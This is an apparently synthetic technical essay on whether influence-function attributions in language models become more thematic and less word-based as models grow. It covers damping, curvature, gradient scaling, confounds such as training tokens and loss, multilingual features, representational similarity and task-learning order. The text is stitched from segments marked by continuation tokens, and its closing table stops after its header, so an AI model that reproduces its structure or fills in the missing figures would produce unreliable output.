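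Scaling the damping to the average curvature doesn't help if the spread of curvatures changes. Suppose the invented model gains a third parameter with a curvature of 300, which neither text nor the query affects. The average curvature rises to about 103 and the damping to about 10.3, so the word-sharing text again scores higher, at 0.16 against 0.09. In a real model, a few very sharp directions could have a similar effect on the rest of their layer. Using one tenth of the average at every size is sensible, but it makes the rankings comparable only if curvature is distributed similarly at each size.

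Sindlinger and colleagues provide some evidence on how much damping matters. They compared damping multipliers of 0.1 and 0.01 on their largest model, and the share of the top ten sentences that contained the grammatical pattern under study changed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and two settings, and the measure doesn't distinguish sentences that share the query's words from those that don't.

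The 2023 study also approximated curvature more coarsely for the largest models than for the small one. To save memory on the largest models, Grosse and colleagues divided the curvature within each layer into blocks and ignored interactions between them. It is unclear how this difference affects the rankings.

Grosse and colleagues also tested their compression of the query gradients on the 52-billion-parameter model and found negligible error. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the same approach with two schemes that compress the training gradients instead. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, but the share of relevant sentences in the top ten was never more than 6 percentage points below the best scheme's. Although they used just 16 query pairs for each grammatical pattern, the result suggests that the kind of text near the top of a ranking is more stable than the particular texts.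 This is a reason to trust descriptions of 50 or 100 passages more than one striking example.

The choice of parameters may also matter. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) divided the trainable parameters of an image-generating model into 128 groups and computed attribution scores from each group alone. Some groups predicted the effects of changing the training data much better than others. The 2023 scores leave out attention parameters, so if these account for more of the learning at some model sizes than at others, the share of influence the scores miss will vary with model size.

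### Models trained with and without a grammatical pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues controlled what their models could learn in order to test whether influence scores find the right training data. For each of four grammatical patterns, they divided the training text into sentences with the pattern and sentences without it. They trained one model on all the text and another, with the same starting parameters, only on the sentences without the pattern. They then selected test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these pairs, an accurate method should give high scores to the sentences that the filtered model never saw.

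The researchers compared K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction), TrackStar and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature. They used BM25 as a baseline. For each pair, they ranked a sample of 5 million sentences by influence on the correct sentence minus influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern.

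| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few / all cars | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Question word order | Which girls ran / Which ran girls | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

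K-FAC did best on all four patterns, which supports the use of a closely related method in 2023. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched K-FAC on question word order, but did worse on the other two patterns. Its success with reflexives is unsurprising because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so a word search only has to find that pronoun.

These percentages measure accuracy only approximately. In a manual check, the filter for question word order found only 62 per cent of the relevant sentences, and only 62 per cent of the sentences it selected were relevant. The result for reflexives also depends on which test pairs count as learned. Adjusting that criterion for sentence length raised K-FAC's figure from 30.3 to 46.2 per cent but did not change the order of the three methods.

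Most of the other sentences that K-FAC retrieved had some grammatical connection with the query. For negative polarity, for example, a sentence might contain a negation or a word like "anymore", but not both. The model could have learned from these partial matches, but they are weaker evidence than complete matches because negations are common in ordinary text.

Sentences with the full pattern usually also repeated a word from the query. Depending on the training budget, 96 to 99 per cent of the retrieved sentences with a reflexive pronoun used the same pronoun as the query. For negative polarity, 15 to 24 per cent used a different word of the same type. A method can therefore find the right grammatical pattern mostly through shared words. A high percentage in the table doesn't show that a model has generalised beyond wording.

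### Reflexives and the size of the training set

Detailed results from Sindlinger and colleagues allow a closer look at the shift from reflexives to related constructions as the training set grew.

| Training tokens | Parameters | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of filtered model | Pairs only the full model got right | Pairs only the filtered model got right | Retrieved sentences with a reflexive |
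|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 125 million | 58.1% | 61.7% | 276 | 312 | 7,279 |
| 130 million | 125 million | 59.6% | 56.9% | 252 | 225 | 7,361 |
| 1.3 billion | 125 million | 74.7% | 30.5% | 499 | 57 | 5,019 |
| 5.6 billion | 356 million | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 4,448 |

Judging by the size of the numbers, the last column seems to cover the top ten sentences for each of the 1,000 test pairs. If so, the share of those sentences with a reflexive fell from about 73 to 44 per cent. Most of the fall came between 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens, before the switch to a larger model.

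The results for the smallest training set are particularly hard to interpret. The filtered model did slightly better than the full one, so the reflexive sentences did not help overall. The 276 pairs that only the full model got right are probably mostly due to chance, since there were 312 that only the filtered model got right. Yet this is one of the two training sets for which K-FAC retrieved the most reflexive sentences. K-FAC may have been matching pronouns that the model had not yet learned to use correctly.

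With 1.3 billion tokens, removing the reflexive sentences lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points, so they clearly mattered, but fewer of them appeared near the top of the influence ranking. The model may also have been learning from related sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee", or K-FAC may have missed more of the sentences that mattered. We can't tell which from retraining, because the filter removed every sentence in which it found a reflexive pronoun. A model that has hardly ever seen "himself" or "herself" will struggle to choose between them, whatever it has learned from related constructions.

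The results also depend on the ranking method. For reflexives and negative polarity, ranking training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone turned up far fewer examples of the pattern than comparing the correct and incorrect sentences. The 2023 study had no incorrect completion to compare with, so its rankings could include more passages that share only an incidental feature with the query.

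The same experiment on facts gives weaker evidence. For a model trained on Wikipedia, removing sentences that supported the tested facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The filtered model missed 261 facts that the full model got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model missed, partly because removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a likely wrong answer to other questions. At best, 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. This low figure may reflect errors in the scores, or the removed sentences may not have been the model's main source for many of these facts.

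### Gradient length, randomness and the choice of target

Scaling all gradients to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, can change the ranking of passages as much as damping can. In the invented example with a damping of 10, the word-sharing text scored 0.16 and the thematic text 0.10. If we correct the gradients for curvature and then scale them to equal length, the thematic text scores 0.80 and the word-sharing text 0.60, because the word-sharing text's longer gradient no longer raises its score.

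If the small model's large corrections for rare strings explain part of the 2023 shift, scaling the gradients should make the shift smaller. But scaling can also rank very short texts too highly. In the factual tests, 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think scaling gives too much weight to a single name in such a short text.

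Randomness in training makes any comparison of scores less certain. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, as finding that the effect of removing one example depends heavily on chance variation in retraining. A score can therefore be accurate for one training run but not typical of other runs.

The scores also depend on what researchers choose to explain. The usual target is the model's loss on a query, which reflects everything about the text, including its wording and format. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that using this target tends to turn up examples connected with generic concepts in the query rather than the trait under study. Using the concept itself as the target turns up relevant examples more directly.

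A concept-based target could make comparisons across sizes less dependent on the wording of each query, but researchers would first have to identify the same concept in every model. If a concept is easier to isolate in larger models, that difference in measurement could still make the results look better at larger sizes.

### What errors in the scores could explain

Random errors probably don't explain the 2023 shift, because they would bring up irrelevant passages at both sizes. Instead, the large model's passages were mostly thematic, while the small model's repeatedly matched one word. A systematic change in the balance between these two kinds of influence is more plausible. Both models might learn from both kinds of passage, while differences in damping, curvature or gradient length determine which kind ranks first.

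This problem affects the translation experiment less. In the invented example, translating the query removes the shared wording and changes the query's gradient from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The word-sharing text then scores zero at any level of damping, while translation does not change the thematic text's score. Influence that remains after translation is therefore hard to attribute to damping.

The absence of such influence in the small model is easier to question, because damping could have put passages that share words with the query, rather than thematically related ones, into the English top ten that Grosse and colleagues tested.

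## Is model size the cause, or something that changes with it?

Even if influence scores were equally accurate at every size, a shift towards thematic passages would not show that the number of parameters caused it. Developers usually train larger models with more computing power, and often on more text. These models also predict text better and answer more questions correctly. Any of these differences could change which passages have the most influence. If one of them explains the shift, a small model might show it too after longer or better training. This is a realistic possibility, since small recent models outperform larger, older ones on one test of copying.

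### What changes along with the number of parameters

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The table lists the main things that tend to change with model size, how each could make influence more thematic at a fixed size, and a comparison that would isolate its effect.

| What changes | How it could make influence more thematic at a fixed size | Comparison that would isolate it |
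|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | The model has seen more rewordings of each idea, and has little left to learn from common strings | One model at several points in its training |
| Compute | At a fixed size, more compute means more training, so the effect is the same as for tokens | Different sizes with equal compute |
| Final loss | Better predictions shrink the corrections for rare strings | Different sizes at the same loss |
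| Competence on the query | Texts that use a method can strengthen a method the model already has | Queries that every model answers equally well |
| Depth and width | Extra middle layers could add thematic influence | Equal parameter counts in different shapes |
| Data mixture | More text on the query's theme gives more thematic passages to find | One size with several mixtures, or one mixture for all sizes |
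| Post-training | The model already expects an assistant's style, so more of the gradient comes from the content of a reply | The same model before and after fine-tuning |

No comparison of two model sizes can hold training text, compute and loss all equal. If both models train on the same text, the larger one uses more compute and normally reaches a lower loss. With equal compute, the larger model has to train on less text. To compare them at equal loss, researchers usually have to stop the larger model early, so it has seen less text. Comparing models trained on the same text shows what a developer gains by training a larger one, while comparing them at equal loss shows whether size does anything beyond improving predictions.

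Even if all four models in the 2023 study trained on the same amount of text, the largest would have used about 64 times as much compute as the smallest and almost certainly reached a lower loss. The shift in their influential passages could therefore come from differences in size, compute or loss.

The data mixture matters because a search for influential training texts can only find texts that the corpus contains. The largest model's influences for the paperclip query came from writing about the dangers of AI, and a model of any size trained without such writing could not have had them. Ruis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two models trained on the same data.

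Competence is harder to assess. A model that can't solve a word problem may have no method for a worked example to strengthen. But the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* drew on relevant mathematical passages for word problems it almost never solved, so thematic influence doesn't seem to require competence.

Post-training can affect a comparison between model sizes even when researchers trace only pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues computed the documents' gradients on the pretrained models, but used fine-tuned versions to write the completions and compute the queries' gradients because those versions follow instructions much better. If fine-tuning changed one model more than the other, the mismatch between the two sets of gradients would differ between sizes.

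### Completions that a small model would not have written

Six of the eight queries for which Grosse and colleagues print passages at both sizes are conversations with the larger, fine-tuned assistant, and they are unsure how far their conclusions apply to that assistant. The small model, which has 810 million parameters and no fine-tuning, would be very unlikely to produce some of this text, such as the claim that Justin Bieber had replaced hockey with "ball-in-a-cup". Influence scores measure how much each passage would raise the probability of the text, so passages that contain its strangest words would be expected to score highly.

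We can see why from the gradient. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each one a raw score, called a logit. If the correct token has logit $z$ and probability $p$, the gradient of the loss on that logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = p - 1,$$

which has size $1-p$. A token that the model already expects adds almost nothing to the query's gradient, while one with a probability near zero adds almost 1.

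Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completion contains a rare name and an ordinary word. A small model gives the name a probability of 0.01 and the word 0.30, so their gradients have sizes 0.99 and 0.70, and the name supplies 59 per cent of the total. A large model gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50, so the gradients shrink to 0.30 and 0.50, and the name's share falls to 38 per cent.

This change can reverse a ranking. Suppose one training passage helps only with the name, and another, on the same theme as the query, helps only with the ordinary word. Suppose also that the context match has a strength of 1 for the first passage and 1.2 for the second in both models. Multiplying these strengths by the query's gradients gives scores of 0.99 and 0.84 in the small model, so the passage with the name ranks first. In the large model the scores are 0.30 and 0.60, so the thematic passage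 ranks first, even though the large model matches contexts no better than the small one.

The example leaves out the gradient of the training passage. Including it would probably strengthen the effect. If each model predicts a word equally well in the passage and in the query, the product of the two gradients falls from 0.98 to 0.09 for the name, a factor of about 11, and from 0.49 to 0.25 for the ordinary word, a factor of about 2. A real influence score also depends on many tokens, every layer and the curvature, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

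Size could produce this effect, because larger models usually predict rare names better, but so could longer training of the same small model. The choice of text makes the effect worse, because a model writing its own reply mostly picks tokens to which it gives a fairly high probability, so names with a probability of 0.01 would seldom appear.

The 2023 results fit this explanation fairly well. All six conversations show the shift towards thematic passages, while the inflation statement, an ordinary sentence that a small model might well complete, mostly does not. The binary search query, which is not a conversation, shows a weaker shift, though its single-letter variable names also make it unusual text. But the inflation statement is also the only simple fact among the eight, so the task-dependent view predicts the same contrast. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing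 facts in improbable wording and role-play in text that a small model would plausibly write.

Improbable completions may also explain why a small model that knows little Korean shows no transfer in the translation experiment. Much of the query's gradient would come from learning to write Korean at all, which English passages can hardly help with.

One remedy is to trace text that each model wrote itself. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on "handcrafted prompts and static completions" and proposes a method for open-ended generation. The method optimises the model in two opposite directions and compares the loss on training texts between the two resulting versions. Ruis and colleagues also traced their models' own answers. But two models then have different queries, and even a difference in line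 breaks can change the scores. Researchers could have each model write a completion and score both completions on both models, to see how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from the model.

Another remedy is to use only queries that every model answers correctly. Ruis and colleagues required a level of accuracy that left slopes as the only type of reasoning problem their two models shared. Including an 810-million-parameter model would probably narrow the choice further. Models can also give the same correct answer very different probabilities. If one model gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.99, the gradients on its logit are 0.60 and 0.01, so it would be better to match the models on probability than on correctness.

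Dividing scores by the information content of the completion, as Ruis and colleagues do, is a more limited remedy. A completion with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains 6.9 nats of information, and one with a probability of 1 in 10 contains 2.3, so a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.014 per nat for the first and 0.043 for the second. But the adjustment divides every document's score for a query by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking and can't correct one that a few improbable tokens dominate.

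The adjustment affects how we interpret the largest model's low scores in 2023. On the prompts shared by their two models, Ruis and colleagues found more influence per nat in the 35-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, and they take this as a sign that the larger model learns more efficiently from its data. In the raw 2023 scores, the largest model instead had lower influence. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but low raw scores are only weak evidence that large models learn a little from each of many texts.

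### Separating size from training time and chance

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of completions by using no query. It studies six models from the openly available Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same corpus, and the developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each.

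The researchers measure how much a training text moves a model towards the parameters it has at the end of training. If $\theta_t$ is the current state, $\theta^*$ the final state and $\Delta$ the change made in one training step, the contribution of that step is

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\Delta^{\top}(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is large when the step points towards the final parameters, and the second subtracts an amount that grows with the length of the step. Nishida and colleagues divide this contribution among the texts used in the step and estimate it from the checkpoints.

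In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and texts on science and computing contributed relatively more later. Difficult texts, which the finished 12-billion-parameter model predicted badly, made their largest contribution midway through training. The hardest fifth of the texts rose from about 20 per cent of the total contribution at first to about 25 per cent at that stage, while the easiest fifth fell from about 20 to 15 per cent.

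Size affected the timing of these changes. The models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters gave more weight to difficult texts in the middle of training, and the 12-billion model did so more weakly. In the 70-million and 160-million models, the change came only towards the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that smaller models may pass through similar phases more slowly. Among the top 5 per cent of contributors, no single trend in subject matter held across all six sizes.

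They also used extra training runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters to check whether chance could explain such differences. At 160 million, texts on science and computing became more common among the lowest contributors as training went on, whereas at 410 million they were common there early and became less so. These patterns held across runs with different starting parameters and data orders, except for one 410-million run in which training had failed. In separate tests at 160 million, changing only the starting parameters made very little difference, and changing only the data order made slightly more. The difference between these two sizes is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

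If thematic influence also develops in phases, a small model at the end of its training might resemble a larger one partway through, and longer training might close some of the gap. The study doesn't test this because it measures influence without a query, so there is no wording or theme for a training text to share. Its measure also depends on where training stops. When the researchers replaced the final state of the 1.4-billion-parameter model with its state at step 30,000 of 143,000, the new ranking of texts had an average correlation of −0.55 with the original. A late change in a small model could therefore partly reflect how far the model had developed when its training ended. The learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each training update, also varied with model size.

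In a second analysis from the same study, closer to ordinary attribution, Nishida and colleagues compared the gradients of training texts with the gradient of the loss on unseen texts about a chosen subject, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Early in training, texts on the same subject were strongly overrepresented among the most influential, especially for science. Later, the most influential texts came from a wider range of subjects. Training time can therefore change what kind of text is influential even when the number of parameters is fixed. The model may have learned to use texts on less related subjects, or it may have had less left to learn from texts on the same subject.

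*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also applies attribution to different stages of training, first in a toy model and then in Pythia models.

For factual recall, the study by Chang and colleagues separates size from training time, because all three models made two passes through the same text and the study measured attribution throughout. More training and more parameters both brought influence closer to texts that state the fact. However, the study compressed the gradients, and at the compressed length it used, results for the two smaller models had begun to level off while those for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving. The comparison may therefore understate the effect of size.

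Other results also suggest that longer training can have some of the same effects as increasing model size. Most of the change that Sindlinger and colleagues found for reflexive pronouns occurred while model size was fixed at 125 million parameters, and Bandel and colleagues found that longer training made models rely less on shared words.

But none of these results shows whether size has an effect beyond lowering the loss. Chang and colleagues say that influence aligns more with factual content "as models improve", which covers both more training and more parameters. In their main results, the studies described so far don't compare models with the same loss, so a small and a large model that predict equally well might have equally thematic influences.

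Pythia's checkpoints would allow researchers to compare models of different sizes at the same loss. After the first thousand steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Researchers could find the checkpoint where the 12-billion-parameter model's loss matches the final loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, then trace influences on the same queries in both. If the larger model still had more thematic influences, its lower final loss could not be the whole explanation. They would also need to match the loss on the queries, since two models with the same average loss can differ greatly on a rare name or a line of Korean.

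### Depth, width and other architectures

Models with the same number of parameters can differ in depth. Depth could matter because Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract influences in the middle layers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first four and last four layers of any model handle mostly wording. A 16-layer model then has 8 middle layers, or half its layers, while a 64-layer model has 56, or 88 per cent. If every layer contributed equally to the influence score, the deeper model would show more thematic influence. Comparing models with equal parameter counts but different depths would test this.

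*Small-to-Large Generalization* offers some evidence on width. The researchers varied the width of ResNet image classifiers, which are convolutional networks rather than transformers like the language models described so far. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, attribution scores from a narrower network were much worse at predicting the largest network's losses only when the narrower network was more than 1,000 times smaller. So in these classifiers, width changed the estimated effects of training data rather little over a large range. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of text, or of depth.

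*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models from three families. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text comparisons by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little. How much they agreed depended on the task, but the pattern was consistent across model families and sizes.

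This is mild evidence against a large general shift. If larger models depended much less on shared wording, we would expect their gradient-based scores to agree less with scores based on shared words. But Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned their models on particular tasks by training a small set of added parameters. Pretraining text is far more varied, so it gives a model more chances to learn from passages that share only a theme with the query.

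No published study seems to have traced the outputs of mixture-of-experts or state-space language models to their training data. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing network sends each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. "Model size" is ambiguous here because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Two tokens can influence each other through the experts' weights only if they share an expert. If the router picked two of 64 experts at random for each token, about 6 per cent of token pairs would share at least one. Real routing isn't random, so influence could depend heavily on whether the router groups tokens by wording or by subject.

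State-space models such as Mamba carry a compressed summary of the text forward as they process it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) compared Mamba with Pythia models of several sizes, measuring how strongly each token in the input affects the last one. In Mamba, the nearest tokens had most of the effect, which faded exponentially faster with distance than in Pythia. The paper measured influence within one input, not from training data. But if a model represents a context mainly by its last few words, training texts that share those words may have more influence than texts that share only the theme, whatever the model's size.

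## Do internal representations become more conceptual in larger models?

An influence score depends partly on how similarly a model represents two texts. If larger models tend to generalise more conceptually, their activations should also depend more on what a text means and less on how it is worded, and this should hold in several model families. Measuring activations directly avoids the problems of curvature and damping, but some measurements change with model size even when the representations become no more abstract.

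### Features shared across languages

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated functions. Researchers therefore train a second network to express a model's activations through a large set of features, called a dictionary, with only a few active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as a word, a mood or the idea of an opposite. If the same features are active for a text and its translation, the model represents part of the meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language.

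Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the computation they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts.

To check that these features caused the answers, the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with English features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as normal, so the experiment is better evidence of what these features can do than of how the model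 ordinarily uses them.

To compare model sizes, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They calculated the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 300 features in English and 300 in Chinese, and 100 are active in both, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

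The first and last layers used mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers used many more features that were shared across languages. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French. Chinese has no alphabet in common with either language, so shared spelling can't explain much of the overlap. The result fits the 2023 finding that influence across languages grew with model size.

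Lindsey and colleagues conclude that multilingual features make up a larger share of the representations in larger models. However, they compared only one pair of models, which may differ in more than size. If Haiku trained on more Chinese text, for example, that alone could have increased the overlap between languages. The shared representation also favours English, since many of its features have stronger direct connections to English output words than to their French or Chinese equivalents.

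Later work has looked for the same kind of sharing in other models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applied the same type of dictionary to models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared features appeared even when no language dominated the training text, so they are not just a side effect of translating everything into English. *The Same but Different* compared multilingual and monolingual models of English and Chinese, and found evidence that models use the same internal circuit for a grammatical process common to both languages. The 8-billion-parameter versions of the open models Llama 3 and Aya also have features for grammatical concepts that many languages share. These findings make it likely that sharing is common across model families, but they don't show that it increases with size.

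### Similarity between models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, despite differences in architecture, training data and even type of input. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis and supported it with evidence that more capable models had more similar representations. If models from different developers converge in this way, a change in how one family generalises is more likely to occur in the others.

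A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same $n$ texts through two models and collect the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After centring each column on zero, they compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern, up to rotation and overall scale.

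Wide models get high scores even if they have nothing in common. If both matrices contain independent random numbers, with $n$ texts and $d$ numbers per text, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 texts, that is 0.09 for a model with 100 numbers per text and 0.80 for one with 4,000. Depth can have a similar effect if researchers report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. There are 144 possible pairs of layers for two 12-layer models and 6,400 for two 80-layer models, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

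*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by permutation. Shuffling the texts in one matrix breaks the correspondence between rows, so any remaining similarity must come from the shape of the matrices. Repeating this many times gives the score to expect from unrelated representations, and only similarity above that level counts.

According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this correction largely removed the increase in similarity with model size for CKA and two other measures of overall arrangement (SVCCA and Procrustes distance). The increase remained clear for measures based on nearest neighbours, which list the texts closest to a given text in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If each list contains 10 of 1,000 texts, unrelated models will share about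 1 per cent of the entries, however wide the models are. Larger models are therefore more alike in which texts they place close together, but not much more alike in how far apart they place texts.

Agreement about neighbours still doesn't show that the neighbours share a meaning. Two models could agree because both place texts with the same words together. Shared wording could also explain part of the similarity that Gröger and colleagues found between models of different types of input, such as images and text, though less easily, because a photograph has no wording. Most captions of photographs of dogs contain the word "dog", so a language model that grouped captions purely by their words would partly match an image model that grouped photographs by what they show. Separating the effects of wording and meaning requires texts whose similarity in wording doesn't match their similarity in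 meaning.

### Paraphrases and distractors

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, built their main test from sets of three texts: an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. One original is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes." Its paraphrase describes individuals positioned close to the table, and its distractor changes "open" to "closed".

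At every layer, the researchers turned each sentence into a single list of numbers, either by averaging the activations of all its tokens or by taking those of the last token. They then measured the distances between the three sentences. A model succeeds on an item if

$$d(\text{original},\text{paraphrase})<\min\{d(\text{original},\text{distractor}),\;d(\text{paraphrase},\text{distractor})\}.$$

If the three distances fell in random order, it would succeed a third of the time. A success rate well below that means that shared wording brings sentences closer together than shared meaning does.

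The researchers ran 125,000 comparisons on CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts in which the distractor names a different person or place. They also used SugarCrepe++, with 4,752 sets of image captions in which the distractor changes or swaps an object, an attribute or a relation.

Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) showed much the same pattern. Shared wording caused errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction tuning made almost no difference in the first half of the network but improved results in the second half. On the captions, both models made many errors even near the final layer.

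The researchers also tested Qwen3-Embedding (8 billion parameters) and KaLM-Embedding (12 billion parameters, derived from Gemma 3), two models trained to give texts with similar meanings similar representations. Both were almost perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object, but struggled when it changed only a colour, a size or who was doing what to whom.

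These results count against a strong version of the general claim, because models from three families, with up to 12 billion parameters, still depend on wording. The results don't show whether this dependence weakens with size, since the study includes only one size from each family. Comparing the 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model would mix the effect of size with differences in data and design. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on CounterFact, where the larger Gemma model did worse, which suggests that the training objective can matter more than size over this range.

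The results by depth seem to contradict the translation experiments. Errors were most common roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the network, yet Lindsey and colleagues found the most language-independent features in the middle layers, and Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract influences there in their 52-billion-parameter model. Rizwan and colleagues also found that the exact input words were hardest to recover from the activations in this region with a linear classifier, so the middle layers seem to discard wording, although they don't yet arrange sentences neatly by meaning.

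The two tests also differ in difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues compared translations with unrelated paragraphs, so a model that represented only the general subject would pass. The pizza distractor is on the same subject as the original, so the model must represent a detail to pass. Middle layers could be good at representing subjects independently of language but poor at separating open boxes from closed ones.

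Distances between activations don't show how a model uses them. Rizwan and colleagues came closer to showing this with model editing, which changes a model's parameters to replace a stored fact. They made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and then gave it prompts about other facts that the edits should not have affected. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6 per cent of the prompts worded like the edit and 49.3 per cent of those worded differently.

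This experiment is closer to influence functions than the distances are, because it also measures how changing a model's parameters for one text affects its output for another. Shared wording increased the unwanted changes, but most of them occurred without it. Repeating the experiment on several sizes of one model family would show whether the gap of 7 percentage points narrows as models grow.

### The order in which models learn tasks

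If every model family develops in the same way, different models might also learn skills in the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When*. They tested it with 91 tasks, including copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital, and doing simple arithmetic and logic. Thirty-eight of the tasks combine several operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

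The study reports high correlations between the orders in which different models learned tasks, not between their internal representations. For each model, Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints from, at most, the first trillion tokens of training and ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80 per cent. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models learned the tasks in the same order. The figures below are averages of the published values.

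| Models compared | Pairs | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 3 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.82 |
| Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) | 6 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.82 |
| LLM360's Amber and Crystal (both 7 billion) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different families, including OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 35 | 0.64–0.93 | 0.81 |

Models correlate about as strongly with models from other families as with those from their own, and similar size seems to matter more. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model has a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter model from its own family. The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between that 13-billion-parameter model and the smallest Pythia model.

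The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned into a single group at the end of its ranking. The rankings of two small models that fail at many of the same tasks will therefore match in large part, while a large model's ranking has those tasks spread over the positions where it learned them.

The agreement also depends on how learning is defined. With a fixed threshold of 50 per cent accuracy, the average correlation was 0.86. When the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best accuracy, the average fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs the correlation was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues point out that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being any good at the task. That is a fair reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the shared order then applies to reaching a certain level of competence, not to every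 measure of progress.

For our question, the order matters more than the agreement. It seems to follow how hard the tasks are for language models. Copying comes first, followed by simple changes to strings, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. This looks like a path from surface form to meaning because abstract tasks are often, but not always, the harder ones. Chained tasks that involve spelling a word backwards usually stayed near zero accuracy throughout training, although reversing letters has nothing to do with meaning.

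The study includes one internal measurement. For each task, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the start of its answer, using only prompts it answered correctly. They then used the similarities between these averages, along with the learning curves of the other tasks, to predict how accuracy on a chained task would change during training. The table shows how well the shape of the predicted curve matched the real one ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match) and the average error in accuracy.

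| Model | $R^2$ | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
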